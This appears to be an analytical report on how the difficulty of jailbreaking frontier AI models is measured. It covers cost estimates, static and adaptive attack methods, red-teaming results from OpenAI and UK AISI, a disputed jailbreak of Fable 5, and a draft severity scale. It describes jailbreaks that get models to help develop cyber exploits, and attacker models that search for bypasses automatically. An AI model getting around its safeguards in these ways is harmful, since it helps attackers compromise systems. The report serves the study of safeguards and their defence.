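Suppose a query costs two cents, 10% of candidates pass the first test, 2% pass both, and r is 1.5. Each candidate takes 17.5 queries on average and the attacker tries 50 candidates, so the cost is about $26. Without the first test, each candidate would take 103 queries and the cost would be about $155.

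The estimated price of a jailbreak depends heavily on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the price of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok as $24 using a simple average and $206 using a fuller model. The four AI models ranked in the same order at every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers could only calculate a minimum cost. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below three in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of no successes would be only 5% (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). This puts the cost above an estimated $14,200, assuming the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and keeps drawing at random from the same collection of techniques, though someone with a better idea could spend much less.

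### Attacks the leaderboard leaves out

The FAR.AI test used only static attacks, which do not adapt to the target's replies. Some attacks included a second or third message, but the researchers had written those in advance too. A language model could reword an attack once, provided it never saw the target's reply. The researchers excluded adaptive methods because running their searches for hundreds of requests on every model would have been too expensive.

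This rule excludes PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and Greedy Coordinate Gradient, so the leaderboard does not measure attacks that a model builds from the target's replies. The omission matters most for the two models that did best, because Timm and colleagues expect adaptive methods to be particularly effective against robust targets, where static attacks stop making progress.

The results for Grok and Gemini are easier to interpret. Combining known techniques in new ways was enough to jailbreak them, so an attacker would not have needed a capable model to generate the attacks.

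### Searches that adapt to the target

OpenAI ran its own search for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. The search combined optimisation, reinforcement learning and other automated methods, and used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With the blocking system off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak tax was below 1%. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the rate fell to zero.

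The drop from 83% to 10% shows how much the safeguards outside the model contributed. The final zero is weaker evidence because it applies to only one attack, which OpenAI had already studied. OpenAI also does not report which of its methods found the jailbreak, so the result does not show whether token search or a language model was more effective.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had more success. In every round of testing, it found universal jailbreaks that got GPT-5.6 to help with cyberattacks, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit, without seeming to weaken the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before the launch in July, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

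FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after its system card came out and found no jailbreaks. This is compatible with UK AISI's result, because UK AISI's testers could adapt their attacks and had information that outsiders lack: the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and live reports of what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI had also blocked the known jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI began.

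Tests of GPT-5.5 show the same contrast. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found one that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. A model can therefore resist 1,500 combinations of known techniques and still be jailbroken by a skilled team that keeps adjusting its attack.

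### How long experts need

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert red teamer needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and a new technique, about 40 times the effort.

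By then, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

These times do not form a simple trend. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, and UK AISI often found the same model much easier to break on others. The "hours" for GPT-5.6 refer to cyberattacks, so they don't show that safeguards stopped improving after the seven-hour result. The testers' access also varies. In an earlier project on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models without some of the usual protections and switched off certain safeguards so the team could test the others separately.

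Expert hours are a useful measure of difficulty, but they don't distinguish successful text written by hand from text written by an attacker model. A red teamer might spend most of the seven hours supervising such a model. If attacker models improve, expert hours could fall even though the safeguards have not changed.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after similar tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them no longer produced working exploits on a standard test. Automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this search used about 200,000 hours of A100-equivalent computing. That figure excludes the computing used by the attacker models, so it is not comparable with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6.

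Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, an attack had to unlock blocked behaviour and leave the model able to do the task well. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had counted a jailbreak as universal if it produced forbidden output on several examples, and applied longer tests only afterwards. The companies may therefore have found no qualifying jailbreak of Astra partly because the definition was stricter.

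SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, separately tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

The most relevant evidence on co-constructed attacks comes from a test of Astra without its production safeguards. The attackers conversed with Astra and changed strategy in response to its answers. For a given number of attacks, OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it avoided unsafe help in all of them. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which OpenAI had not used in training. But OpenAI designed the attackers itself, and an outsider may think of strategies that its red team missed.

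### Contests and bounties

Public contests and bounties bring in people with more varied ideas than a company's own staff. Anthropic's bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers was an early example. In July 2026, Anthropic opened another bounty that lets researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

A bounty without a winner is hard to interpret, because the result depends on how many skilled people took part and whether the reward was worth their time. Someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may also prefer to keep it secret or sell it. The best bounty reports give the number of participants and the hours they spent, so readers can judge how hard people tried.

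UK AISI compared models with different levels of general ability by testing them against successful attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan AI. The models' scores on a difficult science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

This seems to contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who found that more capable targets were harder to jailbreak. But their attackers had to write new attacks for each target, while the competition attacks were already written. UK AISI also says that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or encoding that its monitoring system cannot. Wei and colleagues make a similar point.

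### Fable 5 in June 2026

Jailbreak research rarely affects whether a product stays on the market, but it did in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Within days, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

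Amazon researchers separately found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

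Anthropic accepted that someone had found a bypass but disputed its severity. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It argued that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if everyone were held to that standard. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

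Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers were blocking as a precaution.

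This is good evidence that the reported outputs gave an attacker little new, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have revealed more serious flaws in other software. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome. According to the company, the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail, so outsiders can't easily assess the government's case.

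Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

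### A scale for severity

The argument was hard to settle because companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began to draft one. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The score has four parts:

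| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Results that would speed up an expert |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | Little effort or experience with language models |
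| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | A technique that is public or easy to find |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

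If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that jailbreak would probably also rate CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. A government might object that this rule makes a bypass look harmless until someone uses it for something worse. The rule could also produce odd results when other companies' safeguards are poor. If attackers can easily jailbreak one model, and that model counts as an existing tool, jailbreaking a better-defended rival with similar abilities offers little capability gain.

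### What an attacker model changes

Anthropic's draft scores ease of weaponisation from the point where the attacker already knows the technique. In its first outline of the scale, Anthropic proposed a low score for jailbreaks that take skilled prompting and many retries. An attacker model can do both the prompting and the retries. If a technique works once in 50 tries on average and each try takes a person two minutes, getting one answer by hand would take about 100 minutes. With an attacker model, the person might only need to write the instructions once and wait.

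Assessors should therefore score this axis assuming that the attacker has a good language model to carry out the attack. The experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that this could change scores by a large amount, because their attacker models planned and held whole conversations without supervision. But automation saves the attacker's time without reducing the number of queries, which the provider can still see. The scale would be more informative if it recorded query count separately from human effort.

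The draft gives zero for discoverability to a technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential. Secrecy offers less protection if an attacker model can rediscover the technique in an afternoon. A developer could test this by giving a current attacker model a fixed budget and no hint of the technique, then counting how often it finds the same weakness.

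OpenAI's search suggests that finding jailbreaks can still be expensive when safeguards are strong. Its best jailbreak for GPT-5.6 initially succeeded on only 10% of tasks. At a dollar per chip-hour, the search's 700,000 chip-hours would cost $700,000. An outsider might pay less, because OpenAI was looking for as many weaknesses as possible and an attacker could stop at the first. But an outsider would lack OpenAI's knowledge of the system, which could raise the cost. The cost will probably fall as attackers become more efficient, and OpenAI notes that GPT-Red already finds more weaknesses with the same computing power.

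Attacks written by a model also make it harder to define "the technique", because the text may differ each time. People would share the attacker model and its instructions, and blocking one conversation would do little to stop the next. The discoverability of such attacks depends on how easily someone can obtain a capable model that will follow those instructions.

### What incident reports can show

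Incident reports show that people misuse models. Timm and colleagues cite a soldier who used AI to plan an explosion in Las Vegas, research on how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses advanced models, and state-backed hackers who used AI in cyberattacks. They also cite a Florida lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT helped mass shooters.

None of this shows that the people involved used a jailbreak. Someone planning an attack can ask for ordinary facts that no model would refuse, and UK AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. A serious incident may therefore reflect a gap in the safeguards, or only questions that looked harmless.

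Incident reports are also a poor guide to how common misuse is, because they include only the cases that someone noticed and disclosed. For example, if two companies publish every case they detect, one that detects 80% of its 50 cases will report 40, while one that detects 10% of its 200 cases will report 20. The first company will appear to have twice as much misuse as the second when it actually has a quarter as much. Even a complete count would need a denominator, such as the number of users or attempted attacks, to give a rate.

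The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards that draws on news articles. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), covers a product launch and has a summary written by an AI system. It was included because the article described a model with hacking abilities. Such entries can help people follow emerging risks, but a rise in their number might only mean that journalists are writing more about AI.

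It is hard to tell from an incident report whether a language model wrote the attack. A garbled suffix would suggest token search, but a persuasive message could come from a person or a model. The attacker model may also run on the attacker's own computer, where the target's provider can't see it. Speed and volume offer some clues, since few people could send hundreds of carefully varied messages in an hour.

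Providers are in the best position to investigate because they can keep the conversations. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 partly to study jailbreaks. To help others judge whether a language model helped write an attack, providers would need to publish how many attempts came before a success, how quickly they arrived and whether each one was a response to the previous refusal. They could release this information without revealing the attack.
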